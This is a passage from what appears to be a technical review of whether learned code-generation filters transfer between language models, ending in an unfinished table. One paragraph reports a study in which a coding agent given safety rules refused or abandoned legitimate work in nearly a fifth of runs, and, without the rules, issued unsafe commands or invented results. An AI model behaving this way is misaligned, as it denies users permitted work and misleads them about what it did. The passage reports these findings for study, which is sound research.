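Filters for summaries transfer well because all five models mostly leak the same kind of private data, people's names. One filter learned from Qwen2.5-1.5B rejects any capitalized word after "named", "called", "identified as" or "referred to as", phrases any model might use. Qwen2.5-7B's filters catch the same share of leaks from Qwen2.5-14B, Llama3.1-8B and Gemma3-12B as those models' own filters do. Filters for molecules transfer least well, and their breadth matters a great deal. Qwen2.5-14B's one-line rule against three or more carbonyl groups also catches many of Llama3.1-8B's rejected molecules, but Llama3.1-8B's more specific filters don't work on Qwen2.5-14B.

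The ratio can be misleading because it also rises when a model's own filters are weak. It is nearly twice as high for SQL as for MLIR, yet filters learned from another model catch a slightly smaller share of errors in SQL (22.8%) than in MLIR (24.4%).

### MLIR: little transfer, even within a family

In the tables below, each row is a source model and each column is a target model. All entries are percentages of the target model's failures.

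| MLIR filters from | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama3.1-8B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 74.7 | 19.7 | 6.2 | 14.4 | 15.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.1 | 74.2 | 34.5 | 16.7 | 24.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 23.1 | 11.8 | 84.8 | 19.7 | 19.3 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 35.7 | 19.1 | 45.5 | 49.2 | 26.7 |
| Gemma3-12B | 36.8 | 44.9 | 36.6 | 12.9 | 63.6 |

Qwen2.5-14B's filters catch 84.8% of its own failures but only 11.8% of Qwen2.5-7B's, although the same company trained both models. Belonging to the same family doesn't seem to help at all. The six pairs of different Qwen models average 19.7%, and the other 14 pairs average 26.3%. (Kim and colleagues don't give these two averages, which follow from their table.)

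Llama3.1-8B's filters catch 45.5% of Qwen2.5-14B's failures, the best cross-model result. They include a filter against giving Torch operators the wrong number of arguments, which is Qwen2.5-14B's most common mistake. Qwen2.5-14B's filters catch only 19.7% of Llama3.1-8B's failures. Such differences are expected even when two models share a rule. If wrong argument counts made up 50% of one model's failures and 10% of another's, a perfect rule against them would catch those shares of each model's failures, whichever model it came from.

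Kim and colleagues conclude that the models' errors differ severely. The table is strong evidence that the filters differ, but the errors may be more alike than the filters. For four of the five models, one of the two most active MLIR filters rejects operators that don't exist. These models therefore make the same kind of error, but a filter that lists the operator names one model invents will miss any different names another model invents. Researchers have mostly used software packages to study how often different models invent the same name.

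### SQL: one set that works better than the models' own

| SQL filters from | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama3.1-8B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 74.9 | 39.2 | 47.4 | 56.4 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.1 | 27.0 | 30.8 | 25.2 | 12.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 25.8 | 17.6 | 46.2 | 23.4 | 41.4 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 14.4 | 2.0 | 3.8 | 7.3 | 6.9 |
| Gemma3-12B | 17.1 | 2.0 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 24.1 |

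Filters learned from Qwen2.5-1.5B catch more of every other model's invalid queries than filters learned from that model itself. The difference is only one query for Qwen2.5-14B (37 of 78 versus 36), but it is much larger for Llama3.1-8B (56.4% versus 7.3%).

One explanation is that Qwen2.5-1.5B, the weakest model, provided the best learning data. About three quarters of its queries failed, so its first round of 130 samples would have contained about 97 failures, compared with 48 for Qwen2.5-7B. A model that makes nearly every common mistake gives the synthesizer examples of mistakes that stronger models make only occasionally. But the number of failures can't be the whole explanation, because Llama3.1-8B would have produced about 70 and its filters are the worst of the five.

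The other explanation is that Qwen2.5-1.5B's filters reject too many valid queries. PALLA tested the filters on the few valid queries that Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote, about 33 in the first round, and on 400 valid queries from elsewhere. A stronger model may write valid queries in a style that neither collection contains. The filters would then reject its valid queries as well as its invalid ones, but the catch rate would count only the invalid ones.

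Qwen2.5-1.5B's own results are weak evidence that its filters reject valid queries. If the filters catch 75% of its invalid queries and reject no valid ones, about 58% of its filtered queries should be valid, but only 37.8% were. But questions that are too hard for the model could produce the same gap, and the 400 outside queries make false rejections on that scale unlikely.

Which explanation is right also matters for interpreting Llama3.1-8B's own SQL filters. Kim and colleagues attribute their poor performance to errors that no prefix filter can safely catch, such as `results.status`. Yet Qwen2.5-1.5B's filters fire on more than half of Llama3.1-8B's invalid queries. If those filters rarely reject Llama3.1-8B's valid queries, most of its errors were catchable and PALLA failed to find the rules. Running the same filters on the roughly 180 valid queries that Llama3.1-8B wrote in the unconstrained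 test would settle this.

### Taking the TypeScript ratio apart

| TypeScript filters from | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama3.1-8B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 99.3 | 82.6 | 46.2 | 92.3 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.0 | 71.3 | 71.8 | 70.7 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 31.2 | 20.0 | 43.6 | 52.7 | 20.0 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 96.9 | 61.7 | 84.6 | 94.1 | 48.0 |
| Gemma3-12B | 71.4 | 40.9 | 51.3 | 53.1 | 4.0 |

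TypeScript filters appear to work almost as well on other models as on the model they were learned from, with a ratio of 0.95. Kim and colleagues warn that this ratio is inflated, citing the 100.0% in the top right corner as an example.

That figure is due to the blank-space filter learned from Qwen2.5-1.5B. Gemma3-12B often starts valid programs with a line break, so the filter flags most of its output, including all 25 invalid programs. The filter is detecting Gemma3-12B's formatting rather than its errors. Without it, Qwen2.5-1.5B's other filters catch 14 of Gemma3-12B's 25 failures (56.0%).

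Gemma3-12B's own filters contribute more to the high ratio than the blank-space filter does. They catch only one of the model's 25 failures (4.0%), which lowers the average for own filters, the ratio's denominator. Correcting the blank-space entry lowers the cross-model average by only about two points.

The published averages also don't match the printed table. The table has the lower of the paper's two rates for Qwen2.5-14B's own filters, 43.6% instead of 74.4%, and its 20 cross-model entries average 60.9%, not the published 65.3%. Both differences would make sense if the published averages came from another version of Qwen2.5-14B's filters that caught about 53% of other models' failures, instead of the 31% in the table. The version also affects the conclusion, because all four borrowed sets do better than Qwen2.5-14B's own filters if its own rate is 43.6%, but only Llama3.1-8B's set does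 if it is 74.4%.

The next table compares the published ratio with four alternatives that Kim and colleagues don't calculate. The alternatives use only the numbers they published and the failure counts those numbers imply.

| Calculation for TypeScript | Own filters | Another model's filters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 68.6% | 65.3% | 0.95 |
| Averages of the printed table | 62.5% | 60.9% | 0.98 |
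| Same, without the blank-space filter on Gemma3-12B | 62.5% | 58.7% | 0.94 |
| Printed table, leaving out Gemma3-12B entirely | 77.1% | 65.8% | 0.85 |
| Printed table, counting every failure equally | 88.8% | 65.7% | 0.74 |

The last row gives more weight to models with more failures, so Gemma3-12B's 25 failures no longer count as much as Qwen2.5-1.5B's 420. The same weighting leaves the MLIR ratio at 0.35. TypeScript filters therefore catch far more of other models' errors than MLIR filters do, but 0.95 overstates how close they come to matching a model's own filters. Kim and colleagues attribute the good transfer to a few errors that many of the models make, mainly missing punctuation, functions that don't return a value, and values of the wrong type.

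The bottom row of the TypeScript table is harder to explain. The filters learned from Gemma3-12B catch almost none of its own failures but 71.4% of Qwen2.5-1.5B's and about half of Llama3.1-8B's. They may be good general rules against mistakes that Gemma3-12B rarely makes. Or they may forbid something that Gemma3-12B rarely writes but other models often use in valid programs, as the blank-space filter does in the opposite direction.

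### What the catch rate leaves out

As with the models' own filters, the published rates don't show how many of the target model's valid programs the borrowed filters would reject. Kim and colleagues never had a model generate code using another model's filters, so it is unknown whether borrowed filters would raise any model's compile rate. No later study appears to have repeated the comparison or answered either question.

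A hypothetical example shows why false rejections matter. It pairs three sets of filters learned from other models with a target model that has written 475 valid and 25 invalid programs, the same split as Gemma3-12B in TypeScript.

| Imaginary set | Invalid programs caught | Valid programs rejected | Programs left | Share of those that are valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 of 25 (60%) | 5 of 475 (1%) | 480 | 97.9% |
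| B | 15 of 25 (60%) | 285 of 475 (60%) | 200 | 95.0% |
| C | 25 of 25 (100%) | 380 of 475 (80%) | 95 | 100% |

Sets A and B have the same catch rate, but Set A removes more than half of the failures and rejects very few valid programs. Set B discards 300 of the 500 programs and leaves the share of valid ones unchanged, because it rejects valid and invalid programs equally often. It does no better than rejecting 60% of programs at random. Set C has the highest catch rate and leaves only valid programs, but it also rejects four fifths of the valid programs the model normally writes, so the model would need more than five attempts for each program that passes.

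A filter set is informative only if it flags invalid programs more often than valid ones, and real rules can fail this test. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) examined web applications written by the model DeepSeek-V4.1-flash. They used static analyzers, which look for security flaws in code without running it. Of the working applications that the analyzers flagged, 38.6% could be attacked successfully, compared with 41.0% of all working applications. A warning therefore did not help identify unsafe applications.

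Even with a count of false rejections, we would have to generate code with a filter to know how much harm it does. If the blank-space filter ran on Gemma3-12B, it would reject nearly every first attempt, but each rejection would discard only one token. The sampler would then ban that opening, and Gemma3-12B might write the same function without the line break. Or it might do much worse when forced into an opening it rarely uses, as Biagiola and colleagues' strongest model did with the altered TOML grammar.

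### The same rule can help one model and hurt another

Lunghi and colleagues ran such a generation test with rules written by human experts. Their software checks a Python program after every line. If a rule reports a security flaw, the software deletes the line and everything after it, adds the warning and a recommended fix to the prompt, and lets the model continue. The researchers used the same 225 rules for all three models.

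One rule warns against `eval`, a Python function that runs any text as code. With DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, this rule interrupted 33 programs. Twenty-one went from insecure to secure and working, and none stopped working. With Qwen2.5-72B, it interrupted 63 programs, fixed 2 and broke 23. With Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, it interrupted 19, fixed none and broke 6. The larger Qwen model did no better than the smaller one. Removing `eval` usually means restructuring the surrounding code, which both Qwen models often failed to do.

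Unlike these rules, a prefix filter gives the model no explanation and makes it start again. The Qwen models might have done better with a fresh start than with a half-written program, or worse without the recommended fix. The effect of a rejection depends on what the target model can write instead, and tests on finished samples don't measure that.

The study also gives a reason not to judge rules by their own warnings. On one benchmark, the methods guided by analyzers significantly raised the share of working programs without warnings in all 12 comparisons. When an independent language model judged the programs' security, only two of those comparisons showed a significant gain. Lunghi and colleagues had checked that model's verdicts against human ones. A catch rate has a similar weakness, because it measures how often the filters fire, not how much the model's programs improve.

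Research on advice for models has avoided this problem by scoring the target model's results. *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026) tests advice drawn from the reasoning of four models. Advice from a model's own reasoning raised its score by an average of 3.5 percentage points, and advice from another model raised it by 1.3. On two of the four kinds of task, advice from another model lowered scores by an average of 0.7 points. A cross-model catch rate could not show such a loss because it cannot fall below zero.

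In *From Failing to Passing*, Akli, Akli and colleagues (2026) learned rules for rewording programming problems and found that rules developed on one model fixed 45.8% of another model's failures on a benchmark. Measuring only failures is reasonable for their system because it rewords a problem only after the first program has failed its tests, so it leaves working programs unchanged. Prefix filters run on every output, so a developer also has to know how they affect valid ones.

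### Testing a borrowed filter

A proper transfer test would begin with the samples Kim and colleagues already have. For each pair of models, it would run the source model's filters on every prefix of the target model's valid and invalid programs and report the rejection rates for both groups. The target model would then generate new programs without filters, with its own filters and with the source model's filters. The test would compare the share of programs that compile, the number of problems solved and the tokens used. It should also include several filter sets from each source model, to separate variation between runs of PALLA from differences between models.

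Dai and Wang (2026) report both benefit and harm in this way in *AgentGuard*, though for only one model. They turned 461 records of failures by coding agents into 15 written rules and gave these to an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5. Runs with abnormal behavior, such as unsafe commands or invented results, fell from 69.0% to 26.7%. But the agent also refused or abandoned legitimate work in 19.3% of runs, which it had never done without the rules. On balance the rules helped, raising the share of tasks completed properly from 21.7% to 35.0%.

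A developer who only wants to reuse some filters can do so with much less work. The target model writes a few hundred programs without filters, and the compiler identifies the valid ones. The developer then runs the borrowed filters on every prefix of each valid program and drops any filter that fires on more than, say, 1% of those programs. This requires no synthesizer and no examples of failures. For Gemma3-12B, it would remove the blank-space filter and probably keep the rules about argument counts, which follow from the MLIR operators themselves. The remaining filters then need to be tested together on new valid programs, as a newly learned set does.

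Some evidence from a related problem suggests that reuse after such a check can work. *Codifying the Judge* (2026) uses small programs, written by a language model, to judge the quality of answers. The researchers took programs made for one dataset and applied them to each of four others, after using data from the new dataset to select the accurate programs and reset their thresholds. On average, accuracy was only 1.6 percentage points lower than with programs made for the new dataset. This result is for transfer between datasets, not models, and the comparison doesn't isolate how much the selection contributed.

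Revalidation works best for models that rarely fail, because they provide the most valid programs to test on. If a filter rejected none of Gemma3-12B's 475 valid TypeScript programs, its false rejection rate would be at most about 0.6%, with 95% confidence. In MLIR, only 13 of the model's 200 programs compiled, so even if the filter rejected none of them, the rate could still be as high as 21%. A developer would have to generate many more samples or check the filter's rules against the language by hand.

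PALLA can't learn good filters for models that rarely fail, so borrowing filters makes the most sense for those models. If Qwen2.5-1.5B's remaining filters caught 56.0% of Gemma3-12B's TypeScript failures and rejected none of its valid programs, Gemma3-12B's compile rate would rise from 95.0% to about 97.7%. This estimate is based on 14 programs and assumes that the model doesn't make other errors in place of the blocked ones, so it would need a short generation test before anyone relied on it.

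## How far different models make the same coding errors

Borrowed MLIR filters can miss the same kind of error under a different name, so their low catch rates don't show how similar the models' errors are. Other researchers have compared models' errors directly, by counting exact names, counting kinds of error, or checking whether two models fail at the same point of the same task.

### Invented package names

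A package is a bundle of reusable code that programmers install by name from a public registry. Models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, much as Qwen2.5-7B calls a nonexistent softmax operator. Researchers count these made-up names mainly because attackers can register one and publish malware under it.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave about 40,000 programming questions, half asking for Python and half for JavaScript, to each of five models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. In the fourth version of the study, from November 2026, Churilov checked the package names in the 199,840 answers against the live registries. The models had invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned, so models far stronger than the five in the filter experiments still make this error.

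Churilov compares the models' lists of invented names by Jaccard overlap, which is the number of names on both lists divided by the number on at least one. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini had the highest overlap, 0.342, with 344 shared names out of 1,005. The average across pairs was 0.219, and the lowest was 0.173.

A developer who borrows a list needs a different figure, the share of the target model's names that the list contains. If both lists have n names and share s of them, the Jaccard overlap is J = s / (2n − s), and the share is

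s / n = 2J / (1 + J)

At the average overlap, one model's list therefore covers about 36% of another's names. The range is from 29% to 51%.

This measure still counts every name once, however often a model uses it, and the models largely share the names they invent most often. All five invented 104 of the 2,282 distinct names. These are under 5% of the names but account for 2,699 of the 6,363 invented mentions, or about 42%. Each of the 104 came up 26 times on average. The others came up fewer than twice on average, and most came from only one model or a few. (Churilov reports the counts; the shares, the averages and the conversion from Jaccard overlap are calculated from them.) A filter containing only the 104 shared names would therefore catch about two fifths of the five models' invented mentions.

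Part of that pattern comes from how the names were counted. A name has to occur at least five times before all five models can have invented it, and each model answered each question only once, so many rare names will appear on only one model's list by chance. Suppose two identical models each invent the same rare names, each name once per run of 40,000 answers on average. Each model then has a 63% chance of producing any given one of these names in a run, and the expected Jaccard overlap between their lists of these names is only about 0.46. With more attempts, the other models would probably also produce some of the names found on only one list.

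The earlier study that Churilov repeated, by Spracklen and colleagues, covered 16 models released between mid-2023 and mid-2024. It found 205,474 distinct invented names, 81% of which were each invented by only one model. This percentage also counts each name once, however often it appeared, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that different models make different errors.

Churilov suggests two reasons why models from different companies invent the same names. The companies train on much the same public text, in which tutorials and documentation often refer to a package by an informal name. Models also extend naming conventions to cases where they don't apply. The softmax operator fits the second explanation because it joins a real prefix to a real function name.

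Even a filter for shared names has to match them exactly. Of the 104 names, 54 are a single edit away from a registered package, so a loose pattern would reject the real package too. Mistakes in the checker can also lead a filter to block working code. Earlier versions of Churilov's study listed 127 names as common to all five models, but 26 of them came from correct import statements, in which the imported name differs from the package name.

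The invented names of the two Claude models had an overlap of 0.176, one of the lowest of any pair. Sharing a developer did not make the names more alike, which is consistent with the poor transfer among the Qwen models in MLIR.

### The same kind of error, but not the same filter

Models look more alike when researchers sort errors into broad kinds. *Unreliable in Practice?* covers 86,726 compile and runtime errors that seven models made on programming-contest problems in C, C++, Java and Rust. The table gives the paper's results for C++ programs that failed to compile.

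| Model | Compile errors | Missing imports | Values of the wrong type |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-16B | 1,019 | 56.0% | 19.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 571 | 93.2% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 347 | 57.1% | 14.1% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 102 | 1.0% | 29.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 970 | 55.9% | 23.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 1,211 | 51.2% | 22.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2,486 | 53.5% | 22.9% |

A missing import means that the program uses part of a library without the line that makes it available. This accounts for between 51% and 57% of the errors of five models from three companies. GPT-oss-120b made the mistake once in 102 errors. A perfect rule against missing imports would thus catch nearly all of Gemini 2.0 Flash's failures, about half of most other models' and almost none of GPT-oss-120b's. (GPT-4.1-mini assigned the categories. Its labels matched those of human experts exactly for 91% of a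 sample of C++ compile errors.)

PALLA's filters may be much narrower than that perfect rule. In one of the study's examples, GPT-4.1-mini uses the number type `uint32_t` without including the header `<cstdint>`, which defines it. The synthesizer could use failures like this to write a filter that rejects `uint32_t` in any program without that header. Another model might include `<cstdint>` but often omit `<algorithm>`, which it needs for sorting. Both models could have the same percentage in the table, yet the filter learned from one would never reject the other's code.

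A broader filter could list a few hundred common names with the header each one needs, and it would work for both models. But the synthesizer works from only one model's failures, so little in its input would lead it to cover headers that this model already includes. Even the broad filter would depend on the compiler, because one header can include another, and which headers do so varies between compiler versions.

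Qwen2.5-Coder-14B is a version of Qwen2.5 with extra training on code. It made well under half as many C++ compile errors as the general-purpose Qwen2.5-14B, but the proportions of each type of error were almost the same. This might mean that filters still work better after a model is trained further than after a change in model size. However, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-16B and GPT-4.1-mini come from different companies and have equally similar shares of missing imports, so the similarity between the two Qwen models is only weak evidence that models make similar errors because they belong to the same family.

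Changing the prompt can alter the mix of errors more than changing the model. Asking all seven models to reason step by step before writing C++ reduced missing imports from 56.6% to 40.7% of their compile errors. That is a drop of about 16 percentage points, while the five similar models differ by at most six. A developer who changes the prompt may therefore have as much reason to recheck the filters as one who changes the model.

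### Models that choose the same wrong answer

The best-known evidence that models share errors comes from multiple-choice questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. (The first author is Elliot Kim, not the Jinwoo Kim who led the work on prefix filters.) They used two public leaderboards:

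| | Hugging Face leaderboard | Helm leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 42.3% | 60% |
| Expected from random wrong answers | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Increase if one company made both models | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |

The increases come from a regression that also accounts for accuracy. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a shared base architecture added another 7.6 points. More accurate models agreed more often in their errors, even when they came from different companies.

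If code errors followed the same pattern, filters would transfer best within a family and between strong models. But in MLIR, filters transferred no better within the Qwen family than between other pairs of models.

The conflict is smaller than it looks, partly because the company effect is only two to seven points. An effect that small could easily be hidden by the variation in MLIR, where cross-model catch rates range from 6.2% to 45.5% and only six of the 20 pairs are within the Qwen family. Company effects are also absent from some other data. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that models judging other models' answers are about as correlated when they come from different companies as when they come from the same one.

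The form of the task also affects how often models make the same errors. A question on these leaderboards has at most nine wrong options, so two models with the same misconception will usually pick the same one, but a model that fails to recall the right Torch operator can invent any name. The MLIR prompt also lets each model write whatever function it wants. If one model writes softmax functions and another writes matrix products, their errors will differ even if both have the same gaps in knowledge. The filters transferred better in the TypeScript test, where the models solved the same problems, although the tasks differ in many other ways.

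The three Qwen models also differ in skill. The most active MLIR filter that Kim and colleagues list for Qwen2.5-1.5B rejects malformed function headers, whereas the top filters for the 7B and 14B models reject invented operators and wrong argument counts. Each larger model seems to mostly avoid the smaller one's main mistake and to fail at something harder. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) likewise reports, from earlier research, that different sizes of one model tended to produce different types of bug on the same task.

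The small size of PALLA's learning sets, only 50 MLIR samples per round, can't explain why the filters transfer poorly between the Qwen models. Filters learned from sets of this size catch between 74% and 85% of new failures from the same Qwen model but only about 20% of those from the other Qwen models, so the models do differ on this task. To find out whether they differ in their knowledge or only in what they tend to write, a researcher could ask all three for the same functions and compare the errors again.

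### Shared mistakes in programs that compile

The leaderboard result for accurate models doesn't carry over neatly to code. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models solve 224 contest problems in five languages, and recorded which tests each program failed. If two programs fail Fᵢ and Fⱼ of T tests independently, they should share about

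Fᵢ × Fⱼ / T

failures. The researchers measure how far the actual number is above this, in standard deviations. For example, two programs that each fail four of ten tests should share 1.6 failures by chance. If they share three, the score is 1.75, and if they share all four, it is 3.

The average score was 2.04 on ordinary inputs and 3.39 on edge cases such as the largest permitted input. On ordinary inputs, about two thirds of the pairs overlapped significantly more than chance. Two programs from the same model had more similar failures than two from different models, but the strongest models had the least similar failures. GPT-oss-120b and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.80 together, while the weaker Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 scored 2.40. After comparing the code itself, Nogueira and colleagues suggest that weak models fall back on the same generic solutions.

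Some of the overlap may exist because certain tests are hard for every program. Two programs can also fail the same test because of different bugs, although the researchers found by manual inspection that even different patterns of failure often had the same cause. More importantly for filters, the researchers kept only programs that passed three basic tests, which excluded everything that didn't compile. The scores therefore describe faulty logic and don't predict how well a filter against compile errors will transfer. Still, they make it risky to assume from multiple-choice data that stronger models will make more similar coding errors.

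More recent models can still make the same specific mistakes. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, asked five agent systems running 23 models, among them Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to write the same missile-defence program from a specification. They then ran a million random inputs through the 48 programs that passed an initial screening. At least two programs failed on 429 of these inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. Of the 158 pairs of programs from different agent systems in which both programs failed at least once, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

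Most of the faulty programs made the same geometrical mistake. The programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which depends on the smallest circle that contains them. Instead, they computed the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger. A filter might recognize the wrong formula in a program from any of the models. However, PALLA would never learn this error from a compiler, because the code is valid, and the filter would be useful only for this kind of geometry problem. The experiment used a single specification, and 27 of the 48 programs had no failures.

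### Learned checks on another model's programs

The closest thing to a full transfer test for filters is a test of verifiers, which judge finished outputs. In *AutoPyVerifier*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) had a language model write small Python functions that predict whether an answer is correct, using labeled answers from GPT-4.1. A search procedure then revised the functions and kept a set of one to six. The researchers applied each finished set, unchanged, to answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

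The table gives F1 scores for two of the four benchmarks. F1 has a maximum of 100 and falls when the functions accept wrong answers or reject correct ones, whereas a catch rate doesn't count rejected correct answers. LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems, and ComplexFuncBench tests whether a model calls software functions correctly over several steps.

| Model that wrote the verifiers | Programs by GPT-4.1 | Programs by Gemini | Function calls by GPT-4.1 | Function calls by Gemini |
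|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 79.6 | 78.7 | 85.1 | 49.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64.0 | 58.8 | 96.4 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 56.8 | 53.9 | 62.4 | 46.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 49.9 | 58.8 | 84.9 | 55.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.8 | 41.2 | 54.0 | 49.7 |

On programs, the best set of verifiers lost less than one point when the model changed. These scores need a baseline because a useless verifier still scores above zero. Before the search, three of the five sets scored exactly 41.2 on Gemini's programs, as expected if each set gave every program the same verdict. The equivalent score for GPT-4.1's programs seems to be 37.8. Measured from those baselines, GPT-5.4's verifiers kept about 90% of their advantage on the new model, and those by Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini kept about two thirds. Claude Haiku 4.5's verifiers had no advantage to begin with. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka don't make this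 adjustment, which assumes that the repeated scores came from giving every program the same verdict.

On function calls, GPT-5.4's verifiers fell from 85.1 to 49.7. Four of the five sets also scored 49.7 before the search, so these verifiers probably no longer distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro's verifiers still worked fairly well on the same answers. The source and target models were the same in every row, so the difference must come from the tasks and the rules.

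These results probably flatter the verifiers somewhat. The search chose each set by its score on GPT-4.1's answers, and Gemini then answered the same problems, so a rule that fits only those problems would also appear to transfer. In *Verification Trap*, new problems were harder than new models. *Verification Trap* (2026) describes a predictor of the cases in which an automatic selector picks a wrong program although a correct one is available. After training on results from a model with 7 billion parameters, the fifth of tasks that it rated riskiest contained 64% of these cases for a 14-billion-parameter model and 72% for a 32-billion one. On a different set of problems, the riskiest fifth contained only 38% to 44%. (These percentages follow from the published ratios to the average risk.)

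Language models can also be trained as verifiers. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) trained one on programs with deliberately inserted errors. It rejected 91% of wrong programs with familiar types of error, 84% of those with new types, and 79% of those whose errors came from a generator excluded from training. It also rejected 74% of wrong repairs that independent systems had written without inserting errors on purpose. That decline is modest compared with the MLIR filters, but the verifier also rejected 22% of the correct programs in that last group, a false-rejection rate far above what PALLA allows.

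## Checks that need not be learned for each model

A call with too many arguments is an error no matter which model writes it. A check built from the language's rules, or from a registry of real names, therefore keeps working when a developer switches models, and nobody has to collect failures first. But each language needs its own check, and the check has to work on unfinished code.

### A type checker for unfinished programs

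Type-constrained decoding, the method of Mündler and colleagues, masks tokens as grammar-constrained decoding does, but enforces types as well as syntax. While the model writes TypeScript, the software tracks the names declared so far, their types and which of them are constants. It also tracks the current function's required return type and whether every path through the function returns a value. If one path doesn't, the software masks the closing brace and the model has to write another statement, whereas a sound prefix filter could act only after the model had written the brace.

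Unfinished expressions are harder to judge. In the earlier example, the model has written `parseInt(num`, which passes a number where a string is required, but it can still correct this. The software searches for a way to get from the type it has to the type it needs. Numbers have a `toString` method that returns a string, so the software allows `.toString()`. It forbids `, 10)`, which would leave the argument as a number, and `ber`, which would turn `num` into the undeclared name `number`. CodeLlama-34B originally wrote `, 10)` here, but with that option blocked, it wrote `.toString()` and completed the program correctly.

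Mündler and colleagues prove, for a small core language, that every prefix their checker accepts has at least one well-typed continuation. In the terms used for filters, the checker is complete but not sound, because it rejects every dead end but also some valid programs. The proof doesn't guarantee that the model will finish the program. When Biagiola and colleagues ran the TypeScript version, only 0.69% of its outputs were invalid for reasons other than running out of time or tokens.

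Type constraints removed an average of 75% of compile errors on one set of TypeScript problems and 52% on another, across six open-weight models with 2 to 34 billion parameters. Enforcing only syntax, even perfectly, would have removed 9% and 5%. The share of programs that passed their tests rose by only about 4% to 5% of its previous value.

These gains depend on how Mündler and colleagues ran the test. Their checker covers only part of TypeScript, so they used it only on samples that had already failed to compile. It therefore could not reject any program that compiled without it. Biagiola and colleagues applied the checker to every sample, which helps explain why they found losses. At the lowest temperature, Qwen2.5-32B passed the tests of one benchmark 82.3% of the time without the checker and 72.3% with it. Its compile rate also fell, from 98.1% to 90.9%, partly because the model never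 finished some programs.

A developer who has a compiler can copy the first arrangement by generating code without constraints, compiling it, and turning the constraints on only for a retry. False rejections then can't spoil a valid first attempt. Learned filters could be used the same way. This would make filters borrowed from another model much less risky, but they would no longer stop a bad first attempt early.

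Biagiola and colleagues also tried fine-tuning two of the models to write code that the checker accepts. This raised Qwen2.5-32B's pass rate with the checker by about five percentage points, to 77%, but the model still did better without the checker (82%). If each model needs its own training, the checker also loses much of its advantage over learned filters.

The checker took 11,249 lines of Python and about 400 unit tests, while the official compiler has more than 427,000 lines. The checker still doesn't support classes or other user-defined types. Nagy and colleagues designed ChopChop as a programmable framework so that engineers wouldn't have to build each such system from scratch, but someone still has to write the rules for each language.

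### Running the real compiler on half a program

Generative compilation avoids most of this work by using the existing compiler. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues turn the unfinished program into a finished one, compile that, and return any error to the model while it is still writing. Their example is the faulty Rust function mentioned earlier, which changes a value while a reference to it is still in use. The function should remove a header from a message and format the rest for a log. In a version with simpler names, the model has got this far:

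```rust
fn format_message(text: &mut String) -> String {
    let header = &text[..8];
    text.drain(..8);
    let urgent = header.
```

`header` refers to the first part of `text`, which line 3 deletes. The compiler can't report the error yet because the function stops in the middle of a line.

1. It closes the program. A component that the researchers call a sealor keeps the code already written, supplies the missing brackets and puts placeholders where code is missing.
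2. The ordinary Rust compiler checks the result.
3. The software ignores errors that later code could still cure, such as a call to a function that the file may define further down.
4. If an error remains, the software stops the model, adds the unfinished program and the compiler's message to the prompt, and has the model start again.

In the example, the sealor produces this:

```rust
fn format_message(text: &mut String) -> String {
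    let header = &text[..8];
    text.drain(..8);
    &header;
    hole_val()
}
```

The placeholder `hole_val()` can have whatever type the context requires, here a string, so it causes no type error itself. The compiler reports that line 3 changes `text` while `header` still refers to it. The software translates this message back to the original text, so the placeholder does not appear in what the model receives. In its next attempt, the model adds `.to_string()` to line 2, which makes `header` a separate copy, and the function compiles.

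The error becomes certain only at the dot after `header`. Until then, `header` could be the beginning of a longer name, such as a function defined later. A masking decoder for Rust would forbid the dot and push the model towards that unlikely continuation, because masking can't go back and change line 2.

The sealor should never cause the compiler to reject a partial program that the model could still complete. The researchers proved this for a small version of Rust and checked the proof in Lean, a proof-checking language. For full Rust, they argue it feature by feature. If that argument holds, the check is sound for every model, which testing on samples cannot establish for a learned filter. In exchange, the check accepts some prefixes for a while after they can no longer be completed.

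Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues tested seven models on the two Rust tasks described earlier, translating C libraries and using library functions that had recently changed. In each cell, the first percentage is for ordinary repair after the file is finished, and the second is for repair combined with generative compilation.

| Model | Translation: failed to compile | Translation: passed tests | Changed libraries: failed to compile | Changed libraries: passed tests |
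|---|---|---|---|---|
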